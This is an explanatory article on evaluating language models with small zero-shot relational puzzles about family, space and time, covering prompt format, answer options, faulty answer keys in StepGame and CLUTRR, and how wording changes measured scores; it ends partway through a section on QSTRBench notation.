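# Testing frontier language models on small relational puzzles without examples: how prompt format and answer options change the failures measured

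## What a small relational puzzle is and what a zero-shot test of one consists of

A relational puzzle is a short text that states how a few people, places or events are related and asks for another relation that follows. A small one needs only two or three facts. Researchers use these puzzles to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a script can write thousands of them, compute every answer and vary one detail at a time. Two collections appear often in the literature. StepGame's stories place lettered agents above, below or beside one another, and CLUTRR's stories describe families. Frontier models, the strongest currently available, solve most small relational puzzles but get some wrong, sometimes in confidently worded answers. The number of errors changes with the wording, the list of possible answers and how much room the model has to write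 out its reasoning, so judging an error count requires knowing both what the puzzle involves and how the test was set up.

### Four puzzles and the operations behind them

In one kinship puzzle, Mara is Tom's mother, Tom is Ida's father, and the question is what Mara is to Ida. Tom appears in both facts and links them. Mara is Tom's parent, Tom is Ida's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent. Since Mara is a mother, she is a woman, so she is Ida's grandmother.

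Spatial puzzles can be solved with a sketch. Suppose the well is north of the barn, and the barn is east of the gate. In which direction is the well from the gate? If the gate is at (0, 0), with the first number increasing eastward and the second northward, the barn can be placed at (1, 0) and the well at (1, 1). Both of the well's coordinates are greater than the gate's, so the well is north-east of the gate.

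In a puzzle about time, a line is enough to represent the events. If the bell rang before the vote and the vote came before the speech, the order on the line is bell, vote, speech, so the bell rang before the speech.

With one fact changed, the bell rang before the vote, and the speech also came before the vote. Did the bell ring before the speech? It may have rung before the speech, after it or at the same time, since all three orders fit both facts. The only right answer is that the facts don't determine which order is correct.

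"Mother of", "north of" and "before" are relations, which hold between two things in a certain order. If Mara is the mother of Tom, then Tom is not the mother of Mara. R(x, y) means that x stands in relation R to y. Solving the four puzzles takes only two operations on relations. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about space and time, defines both.

The converse of a relation R holds between y and x exactly when R(x, y) holds. "South of" is the converse of "north of", "after" is the converse of "before", and "married to" is its own converse. Kinship words are harder to reverse. Reversing "mother of" gives "child of", which loses the parent's sex, and the usual English words, "son" and "daughter", depend on the child's sex, which the original fact may not state.

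Composition derives the relation between x and z from the relation between x and y and the one between y and z. A composition table lists the result for every pair of relations. For moments in time it has nine cells:

| x to y | y before z | y at the same time as z | y after z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x before y | x before z | x before z | open |
| x at the same time as y | x before z | x at the same time as z | x after z |
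| x after y | open | x after z | x after z |

The altered puzzle about the bell belongs to an open cell. Its second fact is that the speech came before the vote, and the converse is that the vote came after the speech. "Before" followed by "after" allows all three orders.

StepGame chains more of these steps together and adds irrelevant statements. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work through a story with five statements, three of which matter: X is to the right of T, T is north-east of W, and X is to the right of I. The question is where W is relative to I. If I is at (0, 0), then X is at (1, 0), T is one step to the left of X at (0, 0), and W is at (−1, −1), so W is to the lower left of I. This answer depends on the convention that every statement means exactly one step on a grid. Otherwise, T could be any distance to the left of X, and we could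 conclude only that W is lower than I.

### The parts of a test

Besides the puzzle, a tester chooses the instruction, the answer options (if any), how much the model can reason, and how to read and score its answer. Most of these choices appear in the prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt below follows the pattern that *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) used for puzzles with two facts about three people, places or things.

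| Part | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the facts and answer the question. Rely only on the facts and on what they imply. "North of" means due north, and likewise for the other directions. |
| Puzzle: facts | The well is north of the barn. The barn is east of the gate. |
| Puzzle: question | In which direction from the gate does the well lie? |
| Answer options | north, north-east, east, south-east, south, south-west, west, north-west, unknown |
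| Room to reason | Give the answer straight away, without any working. |
| Reading of the answer | Write a single line that begins with "Answer:". |

The scoring rule stays with the tester. Here a reply earns a point if "north-east" follows the word "Answer:", and nothing otherwise.

This prompt is zero-shot because it contains instructions but no solved example. A few-shot prompt would put a handful of solved puzzles before the new one (a "shot" is an example). A zero-shot prompt can be any length. Cohn and Blackwell describe a whole system of relations in each prompt before they pose the question, but their prompts are still zero-shot because they include no solved example.

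A good instruction resolves ambiguities that the facts leave open. In their family puzzles, Qin and colleagues told the models to assume that everyone was female, which removes the choice between "son" and "daughter". A prompt in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) requires the model to name A's relation to B in one word from a list of kinship terms. If the prompt didn't specify that direction, "grandmother" and "granddaughter" could both be correct answers to a question about how Mara and Ida are related.

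A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. An ordinary model can produce one on request, while a reasoning model is trained to do so by default, and the tester can often switch this off or cap its length. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about time, compares direct answers with answers from a built-in thinking mode under the same prompt. For models that lack such a mode, the comparison uses an added request to think step by step. In an answer-only condition, the model must answer with no visible working, though it may still compute a good deal internally.

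Turning off the reasoning mode does not guarantee an answer-only test. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) gave four models 500 short kinship puzzles. With the reasoning mode off, about 40 percent of the replies from two of them still ran to several lines. Pashby reran those two, asking for a single kinship term and capping replies at 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the extra lines disappeared. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) documents the same tendency in models told not to reason. A tester therefore has to look at the replies before calling a condition answer-only.

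The opposite problem occurs when a model can reason but hardly does. Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. GPT-5.1 got 22 percent of the questions right, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 89 percent for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) at its default setting. GPT-5.1 adjusts how much it reasons, and on this benchmark it produced an average of 24 tokens per question, against 4,149 for GPT-5. Its low score therefore probably reflects how little it reasoned rather than a loss of ability since GPT-5.

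A person or program then has to read the answer from the reply. Yang and colleagues used a parser, a small program that picks the final label out of the text, and counted any reply without a readable label as wrong. This rule is sensible but can have a large effect on scores. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the very small model they started from, scored 19.2 percent on 200 StepGame puzzles, largely because 135 to 140 of its replies hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before reaching an answer. Qin and colleagues avoided parsing by reading the probability that the model assigned to each permitted answer word.

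Scoring can also hide a model's failure to answer with an accepted term. Pashby accepted fifteen kinship terms, and one of the four models, Qwen3.8-27B, gave something else in 106 of 500 cases even when the puzzles used everyday words. Some of those replies were kinship words outside the accepted set, such as the gender-neutral "grandchild". All 106 counted as wrong, so the model scored 64.6 percent overall, compared with 82.0 percent among the replies that used an accepted term. Pashby treats the lower score as the result because the higher one covers only the puzzles on which the model complied, but the gap between them is a reason to publish both.

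A score means little without the guess rate, the share of right answers that random choice among the possible answers would give. For eight compass directions the guess rate is one in eight, or one in nine with the "unknown" option in the prompt above. For Pashby's fifteen kinship terms it is one in fifteen. If the right answer can be a set of relations, as in the open cells of the composition table, a random guess is much less likely to be right. Cohn and Blackwell put the guess rate for such questions at 1/(2ⁿ − 1), because n relations can form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. With nine relations, that is one in 511.

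For any puzzle set with lopsided answers, the score from always giving the most common answer is a better baseline than the guess rate. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the order of events in longer narratives, "before" was the right answer for 60.7 percent of pairs. A program that always answered "before" would have beaten all five models in the study, including GPT-6 Luna. The best of them, from DeepSeek, was right on 45.2 percent.

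All these choices are part of elicitation, the field's term for everything a tester does to get a model to show what it can do. An elicitation failure is a wrong or unusable answer from a model that succeeds on the same problem when asked in another fair way. A missing capability is a failure that persists across every fair way of asking that testers have tried. This verdict is provisional because the model may succeed with the next prompt. For example, when Pashby allowed Qwen3.8-27B up to 512 tokens of reasoning, it scored 83.6 percent on the everyday wording, 11.4 points higher than with the reasoning channel off. At least some of its errors with reasoning off were therefore elicitation failures. The remaining errors could be of either kind, and testers could not tell which from another score on the same prompt.

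### Where the strongest models stand

On puzzles with two or three facts in everyday words, good models are now close to perfect. In Pashby's answer-only results from September 2026, Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba hosts, scored 98.4 percent, and Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, scored 98.2 percent. With up to 512 tokens of reasoning, Gemma 4 31B reached 99.6 percent. In each of three runs, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort correctly answered all of Cohn and Blackwell's questions about compass directions and about before and after. It scored about 92 percent on the whole benchmark, and most of its errors were on questions about an abstract system of 22 relations between regions of space.

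Older and smaller models can also combine two facts. Qin and colleagues tested eleven downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, which date from 2024 and 2025, without examples or visible reasoning. Those above roughly ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reliably drew the unstated conclusion in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They were weaker on puzzles with no determinate answer, a weakness that scores on solvable puzzles do not measure. When the models were told that Alice is taller than Beth and that Beth is shorter than Carol, they did not reliably answer "Unknown" to a question about Alice and Carol, although the instruction offered that word and asked them not to guess.

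Accuracy falls as the chain of facts grows. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) report some of the most recent StepGame scores for a frontier model in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*. StepGame has nine possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time.

| Model and input | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Mean of levels 1–10 |
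|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024), story as text | 93% | 62% | 36% | 27% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025), story as text | 94.2% | 78.2% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025), story as text | 99% | 92% | 79% | 58% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025), story as a grid | 92% | 92% | 86% | 84% | 88.1% |

For the last row, a model first extracted the relations from the story, a program drew them as a grid, and GPT-5.1 answered from the part of the grid relevant to the question. The grid lowers the score slightly at one step, where extraction mistakes outweigh any help, and raises it by 26 points at ten. Presenting the same facts differently therefore recovers much of what GPT-5.1 loses on long stories. However, the GPT-5.1 rows rest on only 125 puzzles per level, and Cohn and Blackwell point out that a story at level ten may need fewer than ten steps. GPT-5.1 also barely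 reasoned on Cohn and Blackwell's benchmark, so its plain-text StepGame scores may understate what it could do with more effort.

Results on CLUTRR seem similar at first, even on short stories. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) asked models for a chain of thought and a final answer chosen from 21 kinship labels. GPT-5.4 got 89.2 percent right on stories of two or three steps and 59.9 percent on stories of eight to ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 86.8 to 56.9 percent. Sonnet was released in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in March, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

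An 11 percent error rate on puzzles with two or three family facts is hard to reconcile with Pashby's 98 percent. Mistakes in composing the facts cannot explain all of the errors, because when Chen and Ma had GPT-5.4 only extract the facts and let a program compose them, accuracy on the short stories rose only to 92.9 percent. The puzzles themselves may explain some of the errors, since some CLUTRR questions have an official answer that is not the only one possible in real families. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) isolates 330 two-fact questions without that defect, and Gemma 3 27B, an older and much smaller model, made no mistakes on them. It worked from listed facts with a forced choice of answer, which is easier than reading a story, so the comparison is only suggestive.

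Few results exist for the leading models of the second half of 2026 on tests this simple. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, scored 74.8 and 66.1 percent in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), but its 255 human-written text puzzles, including riddles and wordplay, are far harder than anything here. Yang and colleagues' StepGame study used GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, only to edit the small model's weights and did not test it. Since Gemma 4 31B already gets 98 percent of short kinship puzzles right without visible working, near-perfect scores from these newer models on two-fact puzzles would be unsurprising. Their accuracy on ten-step stories in plain text is much harder to predict from their predecessors' scores.

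## Writing puzzles that have exactly one right answer

If a puzzle's answer key is wrong, or leaves out a second answer that the facts allow, a correct reply counts as an error and looks just like a failure of reasoning. Faulty puzzles matter more as models improve. The best models score 98 percent on short kinship puzzles, so two faulty puzzles in every hundred could account for all of their errors.

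Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, found errors in StepGame's answer key. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to turn each sentence into a fact, and a solver, a program that derives the consequences of facts by fixed rules, to do the reasoning. On 1,000 puzzles, the system's answer differed from the key's 108 times, and in 107 of those cases the key was wrong. For example, one story placed J to the right of Y and asked where Y was in relation to J, and the answer in the key was "right" instead of "left".

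Errors in the answer key can also raise a model's score. SynSup, a system trained specifically for such puzzles, scored 98.6 percent on one-step puzzles, against 92.6 percent for GPT-3 with the solver. Yang, Ishay and Lee attribute that lead to SynSup having learned the key's errors in training.

### Four checks before the first run

The instruction should state every assumption the answer depends on, such as whether siblings share both parents, whether each statement in a map puzzle describes the same distance, and whether "before" allows one event to end exactly when the next begins.

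Next, a solver should work out the answer from the sentences the model will see, not just from the generating script's records. StepGame's labels matched the relations its script had recorded, but some of the sentences expressed different ones. A solver that started from the recorded relations would have missed these errors.

The third check is to look for a second valid answer. A solver can do this by assuming that the official answer is false and testing whether the facts are still consistent. Suppose Bea is the grandmother of Ada's son, and the official answer is that Bea is Ada's mother. Bea could instead be the mother of the boy's father, so the puzzle has two valid answers. Yang, Ishay and Lee found a simpler case in bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles. Bill gives Mary a football and an apple, and the question is what Bill gave to Mary, but the answer key accepts only the football.

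A solver's check that a puzzle has only one answer is valid only under the solver's own rules. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) built a successor to StepGame and used a solver to confirm that every puzzle has a unique answer. They therefore counted it as an error when a reasoning model declined to answer, which happened more often on longer stories. But the answers are unique only if each statement describes one grid step, a StepGame convention that the prompts did not state. A model had to infer the convention from five solved examples or, in the zero-shot version, had no examples to infer it from.

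In one of those examples, the answer depends on the missing convention. B is up and to the right of A, C is down and to the right of A, and D is to the right of C. On the grid, B is at (1, 1) and D is at (2, −1), so D is to the lower right of B. If distances can vary, B might be at (5, 1), which puts D to its lower left. Some of the models that declined to answer may therefore have been reading the facts correctly.

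Finally, several people who have not seen the key should solve the puzzles and note any other answer that fits. People notice awkward or ambiguous wording that an automated solver never encounters. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a manual check of CLUTRR found several stories with more than one possible answer. If the puzzles come in nearly identical pairs, both puzzles in each pair need this check.

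### Half-siblings, in-laws and remarriage

Real families break many of the rules that kinship puzzles rely on. The first four rows below follow from the composition rules that *CLUTRR* (2019) lists for the family stories it introduced. The last row follows from an example rule in *Less but Sufficient*, that a sibling's father is one's own father.

| Fact | Official answer: who the person is to Ada | Also possible |
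|---|---|---|
| Bea is the grandmother of Ada's son | mother | mother-in-law |
| Carl is the uncle of Ada's son | brother | brother-in-law |
| Dina is the daughter of Ada's husband | daughter | stepdaughter |
| Finn is the grandson of Ada's husband | grandson | step-grandson |
| Hugo is the father of Ada's brother | father | stepfather, or no relation, if the brother is a half-brother |

CLUTRR's 22 answer labels include in-laws but no step-relations. A model that must choose from the list can therefore rule out "stepdaughter", but it has no basis for preferring "mother" to "mother-in-law".

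An instruction can settle some of these cases. If the tester specifies that everyone has married at most once, all children were born to married couples and siblings share both parents, the last three rows have one answer each. (Puzzles that ask how many sisters a girl's brother has also depend on shared parents.) The first two rows stay open, because Ada's son has two grandmothers even under these assumptions. For those rows, the tester has to add a fact, accept both answers or drop the puzzle.

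*Less but Sufficient* found that about 47 percent of CLUTRR's 4,361 test questions combine relations in a way that could also describe a step-relative or in-law. Removing them leaves 2,307 questions without this ambiguity. Only 330 of these, the two-fact questions on which Gemma 3 27B made no mistakes, also avoid reasoning about siblings through a shared parent, which can fail for half-siblings. Every CLUTRR question with more than two facts therefore rests on at least one assumption that may not hold in a real family.

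A solver using CLUTRR's own rules would not have revealed this, because those rules reproduce the official answer for 99.2 percent of the full set, ambiguous questions included. Models that don't know the rules can score much lower. On a sample of 264 questions, with a prompt that also let it reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 44.7 percent without the rules and 89.0 percent with them. In the paper's main comparison, it scored 91.7 percent on nearly the same questions. GPT-5 could evidently compose the relations, so the low score probably reflects cases in which it declined to name one.

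CLUTRR also contained plain mistakes. Yang, Ishay and Lee's system scored 68.5 percent on the simplest stories in version 1.0 and 97.0 percent on a fresh sample from version 1.3, which fixed some of the errors. They still found 16 faulty puzzles among 400. Nine had the wrong person's name in a sentence. Another mentioned someone's two grandsons to show that the boys were brothers, although they could have been cousins.

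### Faulty sentences and miscounted steps in StepGame

*StepGame* (2022) also took its sentences from people. It showed crowdworkers pictures of two objects, asked them to describe the positions, and turned the descriptions into templates. *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024) examined the 214 templates and found 14 that did not express the intended relation. Several had the two objects the wrong way round. One still contained a worker's placeholder, "Object A", in place of one of the story's objects. Another was used for three directions but described only one of them.

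Long stories were affected most because they contain more sentences. At one step, 7.64 percent of the puzzles without distracting statements had a faulty sentence. If each sentence independently has that chance of being faulty, the share of affected puzzles at k steps is 1 − (1 − 0.0764)ᵏ, or 32.8 percent at five steps and 54.8 percent at ten. Li and colleagues counted 32.5 and 54.3 percent.

A faulty sentence does not always change the answer, because it may be irrelevant to the question or may shift an object without changing the overall direction. In Yang, Ishay and Lee's test, which included irrelevant statements, disagreement with the key rose only from 7.4 percent at one step to 11.7 percent at ten.

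Li and colleagues corrected the templates and removed any sentences they could not repair. On the corrected puzzles, GPT-3 with the solver got 998 of 1,000 right, up from about 90 percent. GPT-4 working alone, with a few solved examples, still fell from 100 percent accuracy at one step to 70 percent at two and 25 percent at ten, on 20 puzzles per level. The faulty key had made GPT-3 seem worse at reading the sentences than it was, but it had not caused the drop in accuracy on longer stories.

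A StepGame path could loop back on itself, leaving a shorter route between the two objects in the question, so some "ten-step" stories need fewer than ten steps. These puzzles still have one answer, but they can make a model look better at long chains than it is. McPheat and colleagues' generator produces paths that never visit the same point twice, so the stated number of steps is the minimum needed.

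Accuracy on their puzzles also falls as the number of steps grows. With five solved examples, GPT-4o scored 99 percent at one step, 60 percent at two and 21 percent at ten, while o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 99, 83 and 52 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate at ten steps, but their accuracy had dropped considerably by 50 steps and was approaching the guess rate at 100. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

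### The road question in the compass-direction test

A sentence can also be accurate and still have two sensible readings. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,760 questions about compass directions. In the simplest type, someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must say which direction the lake is in (west). The questions cover every combination of six templates, 16 pairs of directions, ten ways of moving, from walking to unicycling, and six subjects, from "I am" to "they are".

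The zero-shot prompt named the eight possible directions and told the model to reply only with the answer. It ended with "No yapping", a phrase Cohn and Blackwell now advise against because it may stop ordinary models from reasoning. The best model, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, scored 0.92, while random guessing would score 0.125.

In the road template, someone walks east along the south side of a road that runs from east to west. The question is "In which direction is the road?", and the official answer is north. This template supplies a sixth of the questions, and o1 scored 0.55 on it, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points that o1 lost overall. The model must have answered about 99 percent of the other questions correctly. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025 that was not trained to reason before answering, missed all 960 road questions and answered the other 4,800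 correctly.

Poor wording is the most likely reason. The question can also be taken to ask which way the road runs, and GPT-4.5's errors fit that reading. In 91 percent of them, its answer was 90 degrees off, in line with the road, and in the rest it gave both ends, as in "north-south". The same thing happened in an earlier round of the test, described in Cohn and Blackwell's 2024 paper. Of the 1,762 answers that broke the required format, 1,595 were replies to the road template that described the road's course. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest asking for the direction *from* the walker. The ten ways of moving add another problem, since someone driving along the south side of a road is already on it.

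Cohn and Blackwell doubt that wording accounts for the whole effect. The road is the only long, thin object in the test, and models might find such objects hard to reason about. But a model that could not work out which side the road was on should sometimes choose the opposite side, and GPT-4.5 never did. The lake and park questions require the same step from "on the south side" to "it is to the north", and o1 and GPT-4.5 rarely got them wrong. o1's score of 0.55 is also about what we would expect if it chose between two readings almost evenly.

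They also suspect that GPT-4.5 trained on the benchmark, because its results are either perfect or hopeless. Training on the published questions and answers could explain the 4,800 correct replies, but it should also have taught the model the official answers to the road questions. GPT-4.5 could also have succeeded without such training, since o1 did almost as well on those templates. Rerunning the 960 road questions with the clearer wording would be a direct test. If GPT-4.5 then got nearly all of them right, neither the shape of the road nor a gap in the model's training could explain its original failures.

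### Events that touch or overlap

Two moments can be related in time in only three ways. Allen's interval algebra, one of the systems in Cohn and Blackwell's QSTRBench, distinguishes thirteen relations between events that last. Everyday words do not exactly match these relations. If a lecture ends at three and a break begins at three, most people would say that the lecture came before the break. In Allen's system, the lecture "meets" the break, because "before" requires a gap.

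"During" and "overlaps" cause similar trouble. A meeting from two to three takes place during a visit from two to five in the ordinary sense, but Allen's "during" excludes a shared start. His "overlaps" requires one event to begin first and end while the other is still going on, whereas in ordinary speech it often covers an event that lies wholly inside another. An instruction for a time puzzle should therefore settle these points:

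- whether the events are moments or have a duration
- whether "before" and "after" allow one event to end exactly as the other begins
- whether "during" allows a shared start or end
- whether "overlaps" covers an event that lies wholly inside another

A puzzle can have several possible answers even when its relations are precisely defined. Suppose a rehearsal overlaps a dinner and the dinner overlaps a party, using Allen's definition of "overlaps". The rehearsal could run from 1:00 to 4:00, the dinner from 3:00 to 8:00, and the party until 10:00. If the party starts at 5:00, the rehearsal is before it. If it starts at 4:00, the rehearsal meets it, and if it starts at 3:30, the rehearsal overlaps it. The right answer is the set of these three relations, because the facts rule out Allen's other ten.

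### Scoring an answer that is open

One way to score an open puzzle is to ask for every possible relation and give credit only for the complete set. *Less but Sufficient* uses this exact-match rule for questions with several answers, alongside two more lenient measures. One of these gives credit if the reply contains any right answer. That suits open puzzles poorly, because when three relations are possible, a model that replies only "before" gets credit despite wrongly ruling out the other two.

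The other measure, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right (precision) with the share of the right answers that it gave (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the rehearsal and the party, a reply of "before or overlaps" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.80. A reply that lists all three possible relations plus "during" has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.86. The scores are close, but the first reply omits a possible relation and the second includes an impossible one. Counting these two errors separately shows the difference.

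The simpler method is to offer "cannot be determined" as an answer. The prompt should define this to mean that more than one of the listed relations fits the facts. A reply that names just one of them is then wrong, even if that relation might be true. This format loses some information, since the facts about the rehearsal establish that it began before the party.

Open and determinate puzzles need separate scores, because a model can do well on one kind by always answering or always declining. *Less but Sufficient* averages a model's accuracy on answerable puzzles with the share of unanswerable puzzles it declines. A model that always names a relation scores at most 50 percent on this measure, and one that always declines scores exactly 50 percent.

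The strict CLUTRR questions suit such a test well. When the researchers removed a necessary fact from each question, the three largest of the seven open models they tested generally declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, still named a relation in 68 percent of cases.

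## Asking the same puzzles in different words and measuring the difference

Even when the answer key is correct, a model may solve a puzzle in one wording and fail it in another. To measure this, a tester can write two versions of each puzzle with the same answer and compare the results. Pashby did this in September 2026 with the 500 kinship puzzles whose ordinary-English scores appear above. The second version of each puzzle used invented words for the family relations, which the prompt defined.

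### Five hundred families in two vocabularies

One matched pair looks like this:

| Part | Ordinary words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | none | nuk(x, y): x is a parent of y. wug(x, y): x and y are siblings. tor(x, y): x and y are married. |
| Facts | Ben is a parent of Eric. Julia and Ben are siblings. | nuk(Ben, Eric), wug(Julia, Ben) |
| Sexes | Julia is female, Ben and Eric are male | the same |
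| Question | What is Julia to Eric? | the same |
| Right answer | aunt | aunt |

Both versions need the same composition. Julia is the sister of Eric's parent, so she is his aunt. The model doesn't have to guess what "nuk" means, because the definition is in the prompt. If its skill with family relations did not depend on the vocabulary, it would do equally well on both versions. None of the four models did. These are their answer-only results:

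| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap in points (95% interval) | Solved only in ordinary words | Solved only in invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 (30.6 to 40.6) | 203 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 (22.6 to 30.6) | 135 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 (9.0 to 15.2) | 64 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 (3.2 to 7.8) | 32 | 5 |

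The first two rows come from the reruns, which capped replies at 16 tokens. The other two come from the original runs, which allowed longer replies, although every reply stayed on one line. Because the conditions differed, the table is good evidence that each model has a gap but weaker evidence about which model is most sensitive.

In another pair, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is what Adam is to Iris. All four models correctly answered "son-in-law" when the puzzle used ordinary words. When it used invented words, three answered "husband" and Gemma 4 26B answered "brother-in-law". Adam is Kevin's husband, so the three models gave a relation that was already in the facts but attached it to the wrong person. We can't tell from one puzzle how common this mistake is.

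### Wrong relations and unaccepted labels

Qwen3.8-27B's 29 percent looks like a collapse of reasoning. However, most of its failures were replies that used none of the fifteen accepted terms:

| Reply from Qwen3.8-27B | Ordinary words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 323 | 145 |
| Accepted term, wrong relation | 71 | 108 |
| No accepted term | 106 | 247 |

Only 253 of the 500 replies to the invented-word puzzles used an accepted term. The other 247 were label failures, which made up 70 percent of the 355 errors.

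A label failure can also be a reasoning failure. Pashby found "sister", "father" and "grandchild" among the unaccepted replies. No puzzle in the set has "sister" or "father" as its answer, so a model that gives either word has also got the relation wrong. But "grandchild" may be the right relation without the person's sex. Pashby doesn't report how many replies were of each kind.

Counting only accepted replies, Qwen3.8-27B's score rises to 82.0 percent in ordinary words and is 57.3 percent in invented words, which narrows the gap from 35.6 to 24.7 points. But the two scores cover different sets of puzzles, 394 in ordinary words and 253 in invented words.

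Scoring only the replies that use an accepted term can make a drop in performance look like an improvement. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard puzzles. When the puzzles use ordinary words, a model always answers with an accepted term and solves 45 easy and 25 hard puzzles, for a score of 70 percent. When they use invented words, it answers with an accepted term only on the easy puzzles and again solves 45 of them. Its score on accepted replies is then 45 out of 50, or 90 percent, even though it solved 25 fewer puzzles.

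The counts for Qwen3.8-27B set upper and lower limits on the share of puzzles it worked out. For invented words, the share is 78.4 percent if every unaccepted reply came from a right conclusion and 29.0 percent if none did. For ordinary words, the limits are 85.8 and 64.6 percent. Because the two ranges overlap, the counts alone do not establish that this model composes relations less well in invented words. Someone would have to read and sort the unaccepted replies to narrow the ranges.

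This doubt applies to only one of the four models. The other three used an accepted term in at least 491 of 500 replies in each version. Gemma 4 26B failed to do so on only four of the invented-word puzzles, so nearly all of its 26.6-point gap comes from answers that named the wrong relation.

### Answer lists, letter codes and reasoning budgets

If the models could not reason with defined words, changing the instructions should not help much. Pashby tested this with the reasoning channel off, using a harder set of 500 puzzles that added unconnected families of the same structure to distract the models. One prompt asked for a kinship term without listing any, another listed the fifteen permitted terms, and a third assigned each term a random letter and asked for the letter.

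| Model | Form of answer | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | any term, no list | 92.0% | 56.4% | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | term from a printed list | 95.6% | 91.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | letter code | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | any term, no list | 61.2% | 49.6% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | term from a printed list | 78.8% | 88.6% | −9.8 |
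| Qwen3.8-27B | letter code | 87.2% | 89.0% | −1.8 |

Gemma 4 31B got 99 percent of the invented-word puzzles right when it had to reply with a letter, so at least 213 of the 218 puzzles it failed without a list were elicitation failures. It scored this high even though looking up the right letter is an extra step that could have lowered the score.

For Qwen3.8-27B, the printed list raised the invented-word score by 39 points and the ordinary-word score by 17.6, which reversed the gap. A list shows the model which labels count, so it probably removed many label failures of the kind described above. That doesn't explain why the model then did better with invented words than with ordinary ones, and Pashby's data offer no explanation either. (A list of options can change scores in other ways too, which the next section covers.)

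Allowing more tokens for the reasoning channel also closed most of the gap. Pashby tried budgets of 32, 64, 128, 192, 256, 384 and 512 tokens on the original puzzles.

| Model | Channel off: ordinary / invented | 512 tokens: ordinary / invented |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2% / 39.8% | 83.6% / 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.8% / 82.4% | 99.8% / 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% / 86.2% | 99.6% / 99.8% |
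| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% / 93.0% | 96.8% / 95.4% |

The "off" scores for the first two models come from the original runs, before the 16-token cap, so they differ from the answer-only results. In the three smaller models, the gap closed because invented-word scores rose by 13.6 to 45 points. Qwen3.8-Max gained 2.4 points on puzzles with invented words and lost 1.6 on those with ordinary words.

With a reasoning budget of 32 tokens, all four models scored lower on invented words than with the reasoning channel off, and Gemma 4 26B dropped further at 64. The short budgets probably cut their reasoning short. Thirty-two tokens is perhaps two dozen words, so a model may run out while it is still restating the definitions and then have to answer at once. With the channel off, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B often did some working in the reply itself. A tester who compared only "off" with 32 tokens would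 have concluded that reasoning makes these puzzles harder.

### What else differed between the two versions

Pashby's gap measures the combined effect of several changes. The invented-word prompts are longer because they contain definitions, and they state facts in a bracketed notation instead of sentences. The program that wrote the prompts also shuffled the facts separately for each version, so the order of the facts often differs within a pair. Any of these changes could account for part of the gap.

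Most conditions also ran only once, with one random seed, at a setting where the model's output was partly random. The intervals in the table of answer-only results account for the choice of families but not for how much the scores would vary if the same prompts ran again.

One remedy would be a third version with the definitions and the bracketed notation but familiar names, such as "parent(Ben, Eric)". The drop from ordinary sentences to this version would measure the effect of the notation and the length, and the further drop to "nuk(Ben, Eric)" would measure the effect of the unfamiliar names. Pashby instead told the models not to translate the invented words into familiar ones, but they translated them anyway.

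### Rewording questions about space and time

Cohn and Blackwell made almost exactly this comparison in QSTRBench, published in May 2026. Their prompts define a system of relations, such as the ways in which two regions can touch or overlap, and then ask for a converse, a composition or a relation's "conceptual neighbours", the relations it could turn into next if the regions gradually moved or changed shape. An extended version of the benchmark puts each question in six forms. Here is how they write that regions x and y are completely separate:

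| Names | Prefix notation | Infix notation |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | DC(x,y) | x DC y |
| Words | disconnected(x,y) | x disconnected y |
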